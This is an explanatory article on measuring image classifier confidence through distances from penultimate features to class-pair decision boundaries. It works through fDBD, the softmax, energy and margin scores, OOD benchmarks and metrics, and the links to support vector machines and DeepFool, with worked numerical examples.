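# Distance from image features to class-pair decision boundaries as a measure of classifier confidence

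## Image classifiers, unfamiliar images and how detectors are scored

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns each image to one class on a fixed list. A network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs has ten classes, and one trained on ImageNet has a thousand. The network returns one of its classes for any image, even an image of something not on the list, so anyone who relies on the answer also wants a measure of confidence. The traditional measure is the probability that the network assigns to its answer. The network also represents each image as a point in a space that flat boundaries divide among the classes, and a more recent measure is the distance from that point to those boundaries.

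### From an image to a probability

All the layers of the network but the last convert the pixels into a vector of some hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector is the penultimate feature, written z. The last layer, the linear head, holds a weight vector w_c and a bias b_c for each class c, and computes from them one raw score per class, the logit:

logit_c = w_c·z + b_c

The class with the highest logit is the prediction. A function called softmax then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

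p_c = exp(logit_c) / Σ_k exp(logit_k)

Suppose a network trained to recognise only trucks, dogs and cats is given a photograph of an aeroplane, and its logits are 6 for truck, 1 for dog and 0 for cat. Their exponentials are 403.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 407.1, so the probability of "truck" is 403.4/407.1, or 99.1%. The probabilities of the three classes must add up to 100%, so none can go to a fourth answer, and they depend only on the gaps between the logits. A photograph of a truck with logits of 12, 7 and 6 would get the same 99.1%, although each logit is six points higher.

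Real networks can also assign high probabilities to unfamiliar images. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a network trained on CIFAR-10. The network's top probability is 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for an image from SVHN, a collection of house-number digits. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) attributes such high probabilities to the exponential in softmax, which turns small additions to a logit into large changes in probability. In that paper, a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%.

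*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a theorem about a very common design, networks built from linear layers and units that replace negative values with zero. If one multiplies almost any input to such a network by an ever larger number, the softmax probability of some class tends to 1, because the logits eventually grow in proportion to the multiplier and the gaps between them grow too. Pixel values have a ceiling, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, as Hein and colleagues point out. But it shows that one cannot generally expect softmax confidence to fall with distance from the training data.

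### Likely errors and unknown classes

A confidence measure can help detect two problems, which Hendrycks and Gimpel treated separately. The first is an error on a known class, such as a cat classified as a dog. The second is an image that belongs to none of the known classes. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the top class probability averaged 80% on misclassified test images and 72% on scene photographs from outside the ten classes. Both averages are lower than one would expect for correctly classified images, so a low value can signal a problem, but it does not show which of the two has occurred.

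Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that doubt about which label fits an image differs from doubt about whether any label fits, and that either can occur without the other. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so low confidence in any one label is appropriate, even though the photographs come from the distribution the network learned. When Li and colleagues paired such photographs with images of unknown classes, scores computed from the logits gave the ImageNet photograph the higher confidence only about 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Conversely, a classifier of cats and dogs may label an aeroplane with great confidence if the aeroplane shares whatever features separate cats from dogs.

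They conclude that a classifier trained only on known classes cannot be expected to identify unknown ones, and that no adjustment of the score will fix this. Practical results don't fully support that conclusion, since such scores separate many unfamiliar images quite well. The distinction is still sound, though, and comparisons of methods reflect it. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) found that simple scores based on the softmax probabilities were best at catching misclassified images, while the best scores for unknown classes depended on the network and on how unfamiliar the images were.

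### Test sets

In-distribution (ID) images come from the classes the network was trained on, and out-of-distribution (OOD) images come from other classes. A blurred photograph of a dog is therefore still ID for a network trained on dogs, even if it looks very different from the training photographs. Most of the methods below are post-hoc scores, which are computed from a trained network without retraining it. A detector accepts an image as ID if its score is above a threshold and flags it as OOD otherwise.

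To test a detector, researchers take one dataset as ID and others that share no classes with it as OOD. *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (Liu and Qin, 2024), which introduces the boundary-based score fDBD, uses the two standard benchmarks. For a CIFAR-10 network, the OOD sets are SVHN, the scene collections iSUN and Places365, and Texture, which contains close-ups of patterned surfaces. For an ImageNet network, they are iNaturalist (plant and animal species), the scene collections SUN and Places, and Texture. Any classes that overlap with ImageNet are removed from these sets.

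Some unfamiliar images are much harder to detect than others. Near-OOD images closely resemble the training classes and far-OOD images plainly differ from them, but researchers disagree on where to divide the two. In *OpenOOD* (2022), a shared benchmark, near-OOD images differ from the training images only in what they depict, while far-OOD images also differ in visual style. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, sorted the CIFAR-10 tests by content, with other object photographs as near and digits, textures and scenery as far. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied for content to give a clear division, so for ImageNet they sorted the test sets by how badly existing detectors did on them. Poor results on ImageNet near-OOD therefore partly reflect how the test sets were sorted. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measure the distance between datasets with CLIP, a separate model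 trained on images and captions, and get three groups. SVHN falls in the middle group for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and in the far group for those trained on Tiny ImageNet.

The standard near-OOD sets for ImageNet are SSB-hard and NINCO. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 categories of ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that the usual thousand classes come from. NINCO has 5,879 images, but people checked them by hand to make sure none contains an ImageNet class. Both are still used, for example in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026). They matter because most OOD sets in the literature are the easier, far-OOD kind, as Zhang and colleagues observe.

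### AUROC and FPR95

Two metrics measure how well a score separates ID from OOD images. AUROC is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image; 100% is perfect and 50% is chance. FPR95 is the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images, so lower is better.

Suppose five ID images have scores 10, 9, 7, 6 and 3, and five OOD images have scores 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0. AUROC is the share of the 25 possible ID-OOD pairs in which the ID image scores higher. The ID images scoring 10 and 9 score higher than all five OOD images, those scoring 7 and 6 score higher than four each, and the one scoring 3 scores higher than three. That makes 21 pairs out of 25, so AUROC is 84%. For FPR95, the threshold has to accept at least 95% of the ID images. Accepting four out of five would be only 80%, so the threshold must drop to 3 to accept all five.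 At that threshold, the OOD images scoring 8 and 4 are also accepted, which is two out of five, so FPR95 is 40%.

If the lowest-scoring ID image scored 5 instead of 3, AUROC would rise only from 84% to 88%, but FPR95 would fall from 40% to 20%. FPR95 depends heavily on the least confident ID images because they set the threshold, so two methods with similar AUROC can have very different FPR95.

Papers also differ in which group they call "positive". Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as positive, so their false positive rate is the share of ID images wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD images. With the original ten scores, catching every OOD image means flagging everything up to 8. That includes three of the five ID images, so the rate is 60% instead of 40%. AUROC is the same either way, but FPR95 figures from two papers are comparable only if both use the same convention.

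### The scores used for comparison

New detectors usually compete against the same handful of older scores. Three of these use only the logits. Maximum softmax probability is the top value of p_c. The maximum logit is the highest logit itself, before softmax. The energy score adds up the exponentials of all the logits and takes the logarithm:

−E = log Σ_c exp(logit_c)

The minus sign makes a higher value mean more confidence. The largest term dominates the sum, so −E is close to the maximum logit and never below it. In the example above, the aeroplane and the truck have the same softmax probability, but their maximum logits are 6 and 12 and their energy scores are 6.01 and 12.01. The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the maximum logit minus the energy score, and this subtraction removes the overall level of the logits. Liu and colleagues report energy scores of 11.19 and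 7.11 for the pair of real images with probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99.

The argument for using the maximum logit applies mainly to classifiers with many similar classes. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, noted that an ImageNet network spreads probability over several look-alike classes even when the image is familiar, which lowers the top probability. With ImageNet as the ID set and Texture as the OOD set, replacing the top probability with the maximum logit raised AUROC from 80% to 87%. On CIFAR-10, which has ten distinct classes, it raised average AUROC by only 0.14 points.

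Two further scores leave the head aside and compare z with the features of the training images. The Mahalanobis score finds the nearest class average, with a distance that discounts directions in which the training features vary a lot:

s = −min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average feature of class c and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. The nearest-neighbour score is the negative distance from z to its k-th closest training feature. Liu and Qin follow earlier practice and set k to 50 on CIFAR-10 and to 1,000 on the full ImageNet training set.

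Zhang and colleagues tested all five in 2023 on ResNets, a standard family of image networks, with the following AUROC percentages:

| Score | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.03 | 90.73 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| Maximum logit | 87.52 | 91.10 | 76.46 | 89.57 |
| Energy | 87.58 | 91.21 | 75.89 | 89.47 |
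| Mahalanobis distance | 84.20 | 89.72 | 55.44 | 74.25 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.64 | 92.96 | 71.10 | 90.18 |

Nearest neighbours perform best on CIFAR-10 but worse than all three logit scores on ImageNet near-OOD, so a new method's success on one benchmark is weak evidence that it will succeed on the other. The Mahalanobis score is barely above chance on ImageNet near-OOD. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report that later work fixed much of its weakness at that scale by normalising the features first, which suggests that the raw features were more of a problem than the idea itself. Across 14 models with ImageNet as the ID set, Li and colleagues found that the logit scores wrongly accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average at the FPR95 threshold.

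### Training and the layout of features

Any score that measures distances in feature space depends on how training has arranged the features, and the training method can matter more than the choice of score. Ordinary training with cross-entropy loss raises the softmax probability of the correct class and shapes the features only as a by-product. Supervised contrastive training shapes them directly by pulling features of the same class together and pushing those of different classes apart. A linear head can then be trained on top. In Liu and Qin's CIFAR-10 experiments, the two kinds of network were about equally accurate (94.21% and 94.64%), but the average FPR95 of the nearest-neighbour score fell from 33.66% with cross-entropy to 12.18% with contrastive training.

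If cross-entropy training runs long enough, each class's features tend to gather at one point, with the class means spread symmetrically, which is called neural collapse. The weight vectors of the head also line up with the class means, and classification then amounts to picking the nearest mean.

The symmetric arrangement is called a simplex equiangular tight frame. Measured from their common centre, the class means all have the same length, every pair forms the same angle, and together they sum to zero. These conditions fix the angle. If C vectors of length r have the same cosine a between every pair, the squared length of their sum is Cr² + C(C − 1)ar², and setting this to zero gives

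a = −1/(C − 1)

Three class means are 120° apart in a plane, and four point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron. With ten classes the angle between any two means is about 96°, and with a thousand it is just over 90°. No arrangement of C vectors, one per class, can separate every pair by a larger angle.

The frame makes the geometry of boundaries easy to work out, and Liu and Qin assume it in their theoretical analysis, but actual networks only approximate it. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, reviewing the debate, note that collapse often appears on the training images but not on test images, and that when some classes have far fewer examples than others, the weight vectors of the rare classes can bunch together. They therefore measure how far each network has collapsed instead of assuming the frame.

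## Projecting a feature vector onto a two-class boundary

The linear head fixes one flat boundary for every pair of classes, which makes 45 boundaries for CIFAR-10 and 499,500 for ImageNet. For any one image, only the C − 1 boundaries between the predicted class and its rivals matter here. A small classifier with three classes, two-dimensional features and no biases is enough to show how to measure the distance to them:

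w₁ = (2, 0), w₂ = (0, 2), w₃ = (−1, −1)

An image with the penultimate feature z = (3, 2) gets the logits 6, 4 and −5, so the head predicts class 1.

### The boundary and its nearest point

Write f for the predicted class and c for any other class. The two have equal logits where w_f·z + b_f = w_c·z + b_c, and moving everything to one side gives the equation of the class-pair boundary:

(w_f − w_c)·z + (b_f − b_c) = 0

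The solutions form a hyperplane, which is a line when features have two dimensions and a plane when they have three. The vector w_f − w_c is perpendicular to this hyperplane, and the biases shift the hyperplane without rotating it. For a feature off the boundary, the left-hand side equals the logit gap, logit_f − logit_c. In the example, the boundary between classes 1 and 2 is 2x − 2y = 0, which is the diagonal line x = y. The logit gap at z is 6 − 4 = 2.

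A feature reaches the boundary when the gap has shrunk to zero. Moving the feature by a vector δ changes the gap by (w_f − w_c)·δ. For a move of given length, that change is largest when δ is parallel to w_f − w_c, so the shortest route runs in that direction, at right angles to the boundary. Subtracting t(w_f − w_c) from z lowers the gap by t‖w_f − w_c‖², and the gap reaches zero when t is the gap divided by ‖w_f − w_c‖². The projected point is therefore

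q_c = z − [(logit_f − logit_c) / ‖w_f − w_c‖²] (w_f − w_c)

and the boundary distance is the length of the move:

d_c = |logit_f − logit_c| / ‖w_f − w_c‖

The vector at the end of the first formula gives the direction of the move. One of the two factors of ‖w_f − w_c‖ in the denominator scales that vector to length 1, and the other converts the logit gap into a distance. The formula for d_c keeps only the second factor. The absolute value makes no difference for the predicted class, because its logit is never lower than another class's.

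For classes 1 and 2, the weight difference is (2, −2), with squared length 8, and the logit gap is 2. The projected point is (3, 2) − (2/8)(2, −2) = (2.5, 2.5), at a distance of 0.707. Both logits are 5 there, so the point is on the boundary. For classes 1 and 3, the weight difference is (3, 1), with squared length 10, and the logit gap is 11. The projected point is (3, 2) − (11/10)(3, 1) = (−0.3, 0.9), at a distance of 3.479, and both logits there are −0.6.

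fDBD uses only the distances. Demirel, Fumero and Locatello (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Relative Angles*, need the projected points as well, because their score, ORA, is based on the angle between a feature and its projection.

### Equal logit gaps, unequal distances

The length ‖w_f − w_c‖ is the rate at which the gap between the two logits closes as the feature moves straight towards the boundary. When this rate is high, even a large gap closes within a short distance. In the example, the feature (3, −1) has logits 6, −2 and −2, so classes 2 and 3 are both 8 below class 1. The boundary with class 2 is 8/√8 = 2.828 away, and the boundary with class 3 is 8/√10 = 2.530 away.

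Ranking the other classes by logit can give a different order from ranking them by boundary distance. At (3, −0.95), the logits are 6, −1.9 and −2.05. Class 2 has the second-highest logit, but its boundary with class 1 is 2.793 away, while class 3's boundary with class 1 is 2.546 away. A detector based on the gap to the second-highest logit would therefore use class 2, while one based on the nearest boundary would use class 3.

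Expanding the square shows what makes the rate high or low:

‖w_f − w_c‖² = ‖w_f‖² + ‖w_c‖² − 2 w_f·w_c

The distance from a feature vector to the boundary between two classes is the gap between their logits divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. That length is greater when the weight vectors are long and smaller when they point the same way. If training gives two similar breeds of dog nearly the same weight vector, a logit gap of 2 between them corresponds to an unusually long distance.

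If all the weight differences have the same length, dividing by it changes nothing except the scale. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, rely on this condition when they use the gap between the two highest logits as a stand-in for the distance to the nearest boundary. The symmetric frame of neural collapse meets it exactly. For weight vectors of length r with cosine −1/(C − 1) between every pair, the expansion gives

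‖w_f − w_c‖² = 2r²C/(C − 1)

for every pair of classes. Any extra information in the distance, compared with the logit gap, therefore comes from the ways in which a trained head departs from that symmetry.

Changes of scale also affect distances and probabilities differently. Doubling every weight vector in the example doubles the logits to 12, 8 and −10 and raises the softmax probability of class 1 from 88% to 98%. The distances stay the same because both the gaps and the weight differences double. Doubling the feature instead, to (6, 4), doubles the distances. Boundary distances therefore depend on the scale of a network's features, so a distance of 3 in one network is not directly comparable to a distance of 3 in another.

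### Reaching the boundary without reaching the class

At the projected point (−0.3, 0.9), the logits of classes 1 and 3 tie at −0.6, but the logit of class 2 is 1.8, so a feature there belongs to class 2. On the straight path from z, class 2 ties with class 1 at (1.5, 1.5), less than halfway along, and has the higher logit for the rest of the path. The projection moves the feature to the boundary between classes 1 and 3 but does not bring it to class 3.

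The classifier predicts class 3 only where that class's logit is at least as high as the other two. This requires 3x + y ≤ 0 and x + 3y ≤ 0, and the points that satisfy both conditions form a wedge with its corner at the origin. The corner is the point of the wedge nearest to z. This follows from the fact that z = ⅞(3, 1) + ⅜(1, 3). The two conditions therefore make the dot product of z with any point in the wedge zero or negative, so every other point in the wedge is at least 90° from z as seen from the corner, and is farther from z than the corner is. The distance from z to the class 3 region is therefore √(3² + 2²) = √13 ≈ 3.606, slightly more than the 3.479 that the formula gives.

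| Rival class | Logit gap | Projected point | Logits of classes 1, 2, 3 there | Boundary distance | Distance to the rival's region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | (2.5, 2.5) | 5, 5, −5 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 3 | 11 | (−0.3, 0.9) | −0.6, 1.8, −0.6 | 3.479 | 3.606 |

### A lower bound, exact for the nearest boundary

Liu and Qin define the distance from a feature to a class as the length of the shortest move that changes the prediction to that class. Their Theorem 3.2 states that the boundary distance d_c is never greater than this distance, and that the two are equal for the class whose boundary is nearest. The table shows one case where they are equal and one where d_c is smaller. In the four-step proof, a class's region includes points where its logit ties for the highest.

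1. For class c to win, its logit must be at least as high as that of f and of every other class. The points that meet the first of these conditions form a half-space, the far side of the boundary between f and c. The region of class c lies inside this half-space.
2. The shortest move into a set cannot be longer than the shortest move into a part of it. The shortest move into the half-space ends at q_c and has length d_c, so the distance to the region of class c is at least d_c.
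3. Now let n be the class with the nearest boundary, and suppose that some third class k had a higher logit than f at the projected point q_n. At z, class k was not ahead of f. Logits change at a constant rate along a straight line, so k must have drawn level with f somewhere before q_n. The boundary between f and k would then be nearer than the boundary between f and n, which contradicts the choice of n.
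4. No third class beats f at q_n, and f and n have equal logits there, so they tie for the highest. The point q_n therefore belongs to the region of class n, and the distance to that region is exactly d_n.

The smallest boundary distance is thus exactly how far a feature has to move before its prediction changes. With ImageNet's thousand classes, the theorem guarantees an exact value for only one of the other classes and a lower bound for the remaining 998, although the bound may be exact for many of them too. The formula is exact for class c whenever no third class has a higher logit at q_c.

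The bound can also be very loose. Add a fourth class to the example, with weight vector (0, 0) and bias −1, so its logit is always −1. At least one of the first three logits is always zero or higher, because 2x, 2y and twice −x − y add up to zero. No move from z, of any length, can therefore produce the fourth class, yet the formula puts its boundary at a distance of 7/2 = 3.5. This cannot happen if the weight differences span C − 1 dimensions, because every combination of logit gaps is then produced by some feature vector. The four-class example fails that condition because it has only two dimensions.

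### Convex regions and the exact distance

With a linear head, the decision region of each class is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Each condition of the form "class c's logit is at least as high as class k's" describes a half-space, which is convex. The region of class c is the intersection of C − 1 such half-spaces, and an intersection of convex sets is convex. Liu and Qin justify using a bound by stating that the region is generally non-convex, so that the distance to it has no closed form. Their claim of non-convexity is wrong for a linear head, and *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), a paper on small changes to images that alter their classification, had already described the region of a linear classifier's predicted class as a convex polyhedron.

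The theorem is unaffected, since no step of its proof depends on the shape of the region. Convexity does not determine whether the distance to a region has a simple formula. The distance to the set outside the predicted class's region is the smallest of the C − 1 boundary distances, even though that set is usually non-convex, while the distance to a particular rival class's region generally has no such formula, even though that region is convex.

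Finding the exact distance to class c is a quadratic programme, a standard type of optimisation problem with a quadratic quantity to minimise and linear conditions to meet:

minimise ‖z′ − z‖² subject to (w_c − w_k)·z′ + (b_c − b_k) ≥ 0 for every k ≠ c

The difficulty is not knowing in advance which conditions will hold with equality at the solution. If only the condition against the predicted class does, the exact distance equals the boundary distance. For class 3 in the example, the conditions against classes 1 and 2 both hold with equality, so the solution is at the corner of the wedge. With ten classes, there are nine conditions and 511 possible combinations of them. A solver can still find the right combination because the problem is convex, so a search cannot get stuck in a false minimum. The exact distance can therefore be found, though it takes more computation than the bound, whereas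 Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier call it unknown when they restate the bound in their review of detectors.

### Comparison with an iterative search

Liu and Qin checked the formula against the Carlini–Wagner attack, an iterative search for the smallest change that makes a classifier return a chosen class. The attack normally alters pixels, but they applied it to the penultimate features. They allowed up to 500 iterations and three rounds of adjusting the balance between keeping the change small and reaching the chosen class. The search reached that class in nearly every case.

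A successful search ends at a point inside the target region, so it gives a distance at least as long as the exact distance, while the formula gives one no longer than the exact distance. The exact distance therefore lies between the two results. These differed by less than 1.5%, so the formula underestimated the exact distance by at most about 1.5%. The shortfall is 3.5% in the three-class example, so the formula was more accurate on real features.

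Neural collapse may explain this. If the class means form the symmetric frame around the origin, the weight vectors equal the means, and a feature sits exactly on its class mean, then the projected point for any rival is the midpoint between the two class means. With three or more classes, the two tied logits are positive at that point and all the others are negative, so no third class interferes and the formula is exact for every rival. For features that lie between several classes, a third class can interfere. Liu and Qin give one overall figure for the difference, without separating near rivals from distant ones or familiar images from unfamiliar ones, so their check does not show where the bound is loosest.

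The difference in computing time is much clearer. On a Tesla T4 graphics processor, the search took 992.2 milliseconds per image and class, or about nine seconds for the nine CIFAR-10 classes other than the predicted one. Classifying an image took 0.53 milliseconds, with or without computing the boundary distances.

The formula adds little computation because the network has already computed the logits, and the lengths of the weight differences are the same for every image. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.fdbd*, an implementation of fDBD in a library of OOD detectors, calculates a table of these lengths once, when the user sets up the detector. For each new image, it subtracts the logits from the highest one and divides the differences by the table's row for the predicted class.

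### Movements that leave the distances unchanged

A feature can move a long way without any of its boundary distances changing. This happens whenever the move is at right angles to every weight difference, because the logit gaps then stay the same. All the weight differences can be built from just C − 1 of them, those between the first class and each of the others, so together they span at most C − 1 dimensions. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 has 512-dimensional features and ten classes. Its boundary distances depend on at most nine of those dimensions, and movement in the other 503 has no effect on them. (These are dimensions in the geometric sense, each a mixture of many individual features.)

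Such a move is impossible in the two-dimensional example, but a third coordinate makes it possible. If all three weight vectors have a zero there, the features (3, 2, 0) and (3, 2, 100) have the same logits and boundary distances, although they are 100 apart. If all three weight vectors have a 1 there instead, the second feature's logits each rise by 100, to 106, 104 and 95. Because they rise equally, the boundary distances and softmax probabilities stay the same.

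An unfamiliar image can therefore have a feature far from all the training features but the same boundary distances as an ordinary image. Scores that also use the feature's position relative to the training mean, such as fDBD and ORA, can reflect this difference. Other methods directly measure the part of the feature that boundary distances ignore. *CORE* (2026) separately scores the part perpendicular to the predicted class's weight vector, and *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) proves a limit on how much the softmax and energy scores can change when a feature moves in directions that barely affect the head's output.

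### Support vector machines and DeepFool

The formula is much older than its use in OOD detection. A linear classifier for two classes computes w·x + b and assigns x to a class by its sign. The distance from x to the boundary is |w·x + b|/‖w‖. Setting w = w_f − w_c and b = b_f − b_c gives the boundary distance for a pair of classes. The support vector machine, a standard method of the 1990s, sets w and b to maximize the margin, which is the smallest such distance among the training examples.

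Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, extended the idea to deep networks and to any pair of classes. They define the distance to a class-pair boundary as the smallest displacement that makes the two scores equal. For a deep network this is intractable to compute exactly, so they replace the network by its best linear approximation around the current point:

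distance ≈ |logit_f − logit_c| / ‖∇logit_f − ∇logit_c‖

Here ∇ is the gradient, the vector of rates at which a logit changes with each input. The same expression applies at any layer if one takes the gradient with respect to that layer's output. At the penultimate layer, the gradient of logit_c is w_c, so the approximation is exact and the expression equals the boundary distance. Elsayed and colleagues used the expression as a training objective to push examples away from the boundaries, not as a measure of confidence.

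DeepFool uses the same geometry to attack an image. For a linear classifier, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide each logit gap by the length of the weight difference, select the rival with the smallest result and project the input onto its boundary. This boundary is the nearest, and only for the nearest boundary does the projection always reach the rival's region. For a deep network, they approximate the logits linearly around the image, take the step given by the linear formula, and repeat from the new image until the prediction changes. They lengthen the total change by 2% so that it crosses the boundary instead of stopping on it.

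DeepFool does not let the attacker choose the new class. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a collection of such attacks, lists it as usable only when any wrong class is acceptable. Simply projecting onto the boundary of a chosen class would be unreliable, because in the three-class example aiming for class 3 produces class 2.

### Distances between features and distances between images

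The margin of a support vector machine that works directly on its inputs is a distance between inputs, but this is no longer true once a non-linear step turns the inputs into features. *Maximizing the Margin in the Input Space* points out that a flat boundary in feature space forms a complicated curved surface in input space. The distance to that surface has no explicit formula, and a point may have more than one nearest point on it.

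In an image classifier, a boundary distance of 3 means that the penultimate feature would have to move by 3 to reach the boundary. It does not measure how much the pixels would have to change. The projected point may not correspond to any possible image. For example, the penultimate features in a ResNet are averages of non-negative values, so no image could produce the feature (−0.3, 0.9).

The distance to a change of class can be tiny when measured in pixels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues treated each image, and the change DeepFool needed to make to it, as vectors of pixel values, and divided the length of the change by the length of the image. The average was 2.3% for one CIFAR-10 network and only 0.19% for GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. A large distance in feature space therefore does not guarantee that an image's class is hard to change.

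The two distances can still rank images similarly. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that this happens if the layers before the head preserve distances locally, up to a constant factor, at least in the directions that lead to a boundary. They measured the agreement in 26 networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 to resist small malicious changes to images. They used an attack to estimate each image's distance from a change of class, and compared the orderings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. For the distance in feature space to the nearest boundary, the correlation was between 0.70 and 0.85 in 24 of the networks, but 0.45 and 0.32 in the other two. So even among networks trained for robustness, whether a feature near a boundary comes from an image near a boundary depends on the network. The question may hardly be meaningful for networks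 without such training, because almost every image is then close to a change of class.

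## First view: distance to the nearest rival class measures doubt

Each image has one boundary distance for every rival class, and a confidence score has to reduce them to one number. One option is to keep only the smallest, which is the minimum distance the feature must move before the prediction changes. If blur or poor lighting moves the feature by less than that, the prediction stays the same.

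Averaging in the more distant boundaries can hide doubt. In the three-class example, the feature (10, 9) is 0.707 from the boundary with class 2 and 12.33 from the boundary with class 3, an average of 6.52. The feature (3, −1) is 2.828 and 2.530 from its two boundaries, an average of 2.68. The average gives (10, 9) the higher confidence, although a much shorter move would change its class. Its large distance from the boundary with class 3 raises the average but does little to settle the doubt about class 2.

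This argument is about confusion between known classes, so it doesn't explain why an image of an unknown class would lie near a boundary. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, suggest that no logit should be clearly the largest for such an image, but this isn't guaranteed. The argument for using distance to the nearest boundary is therefore stronger for predicting errors than for OOD detection.

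### Answering only when confident enough

In selective classification, the classifier answers only when its confidence is above a threshold, and a person or a slower model handles the remaining images. Coverage is the share of images it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Plotting risk against coverage as the threshold is lowered gives the risk–coverage curve.

Suppose a classifier labels five images, and in order of decreasing confidence its answers are correct, correct, wrong, correct and wrong:

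| Coverage | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer added | correct | correct | wrong | correct | wrong |
| Risk | 0% | 0% | 33.3% | 25% | 40% |

The area under this curve, AURC, is the average of the five risks, 19.7%. Lower is better, but even a perfect ranking, with both errors last, would have an AURC of 13%, because the classifier still makes the errors. Some papers rescale AURC so that 0 means a perfect ranking and 1 means a ranking no better than random. A random ranking has an expected AURC equal to the overall error rate, 40%, so the rescaled value here is (19.7 − 13)/(40 − 13), or about 0.25. Other papers report AUROC, which here compares correct answers with wrong ones instead of ID images with OOD images.

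### Two margins that approximate the nearest boundary

Liang and colleagues propose two scores based on support vector machines. The confidence margin is the difference between the two largest logits. The geometric margin first divides each logit by the length of its weight vector, which gives a signed distance for each class:

s_c = (w_c·z + b_c) / ‖w_c‖

It then takes the difference between the two largest signed distances. Each signed distance s_c measures how far z is from the hyperplane where class c's logit is zero. That hyperplane is not a class-pair boundary, and crossing it does not necessarily change the prediction.

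For z = (3, 2), the logits are 6, 4 and −5, and the signed distances are 3, 2 and −3.54. The confidence margin is therefore 2 and the geometric margin is 1, while the distance to the nearest boundary is 0.707. When the two weight vectors have equal length and form an angle θ, the geometric margin and the boundary distance are related by

boundary distance = geometric margin / (2 sin(θ/2))

The first two weight vectors in the example are at right angles, so the divisor is 1.414. For two similar breeds of dog with weight vectors only 20° apart, the divisor would be 0.347, and the boundary distance would be almost three times the geometric margin. The geometric margin does not correct for this angle, and the confidence margin does not correct for either the angle or the lengths of the weight vectors. In the symmetric frame of neural collapse, all three scores rank images identically.

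The geometric margin can also measure confidence in a class the classifier did not predict. The feature (1, −2.7) has logits 2, −5.4 and 1.7, so the head predicts class 1. Its signed distances are 1, −2.7 and 1.20, so the geometric margin is class 3's lead of 0.20 over class 1. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that logits and distances can rank the classes differently, but found that the two margins usually perform alike.

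Liang and colleagues trace the confidence margin to support vector machines and a 1989 handwriting recogniser, and report that they found no other use of it for selective classification. But *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) had already listed it among existing confidence scores, citing work from 2018 and 2023.

### Rescaling the logits

Doubling a head's weights and biases changes neither the boundary distances nor the geometric margins. It doubles every confidence margin, so their order stays the same too. Softmax probabilities, however, can change order. Take two images:

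| Logits | Confidence margin | Top probability | Top probability after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, −5 | 1 | 73.1% | 88.1% |
| 5, 3.5, 3.5 | 1.5 | 69.1% | 90.9% |

The image with one close rival has the higher top probability before the scale is doubled, and the image with two slightly more distant rivals has the higher one afterward. The top probability depends on the gaps to all the rivals, and a larger scale gives more weight to the smallest gap. Liang and colleagues prove that, as the scale grows without limit, the softmax ranking approaches the ranking by confidence margin. When the scale is close to zero, the exponentials are almost linear, so softmax ranks images by the sum of their gaps to all rivals. Between these extremes, softmax counts every rival but gives closer ones more weight.

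A stable ranking isn't necessarily a good one. If the original probabilities in the table are accurate, the second image is more likely to be misclassified, even though its nearest rival is further behind. Heng and Soh (2025) show in *Know When to Abstain* that ranking by the top probability is optimal if that probability equals the true chance that the answer is correct. The confidence margin is optimal too if the classes from third place down also have negligible probability compared with the second. With only two classes, the margin and the softmax probability always give the same ranking. The nearest rival can therefore mislead when there are several serious competitors.

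Liang and colleagues use a two-dimensional example to argue for margins. Four classes form round clouds, one in each quadrant, with centres at distance 1 from the origin. The classifier's weight vectors are the four centres, so both margins equal √2 times the distance to the nearest boundary, and the example tests the nearest-boundary view exactly. When each score rejects 20% of the points, the margins reject those along the boundaries, while softmax mostly rejects those near the origin, where all four classes meet. Softmax accepts some points almost on a boundary but far from the origin, because two tied classes still get about 50% each.

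The margins had the lowest risk–coverage curve of the scores compared. This remained true after random shifts of up to 0.5 in each coordinate, but not at high coverage when the shifts reached 2 and the classes were thoroughly mixed. However, the softmax scores in this comparison used the wrong scale. The clouds have variance 0.15, so multiplying the logits by 1/0.15, or about 6.7, makes the softmax probabilities equal the true class probabilities. No score can be expected to do better than those on the unshifted points. The example is good evidence that an arbitrary scale can harm softmax, but not that distance to the nearest boundary is the best measure of doubt.

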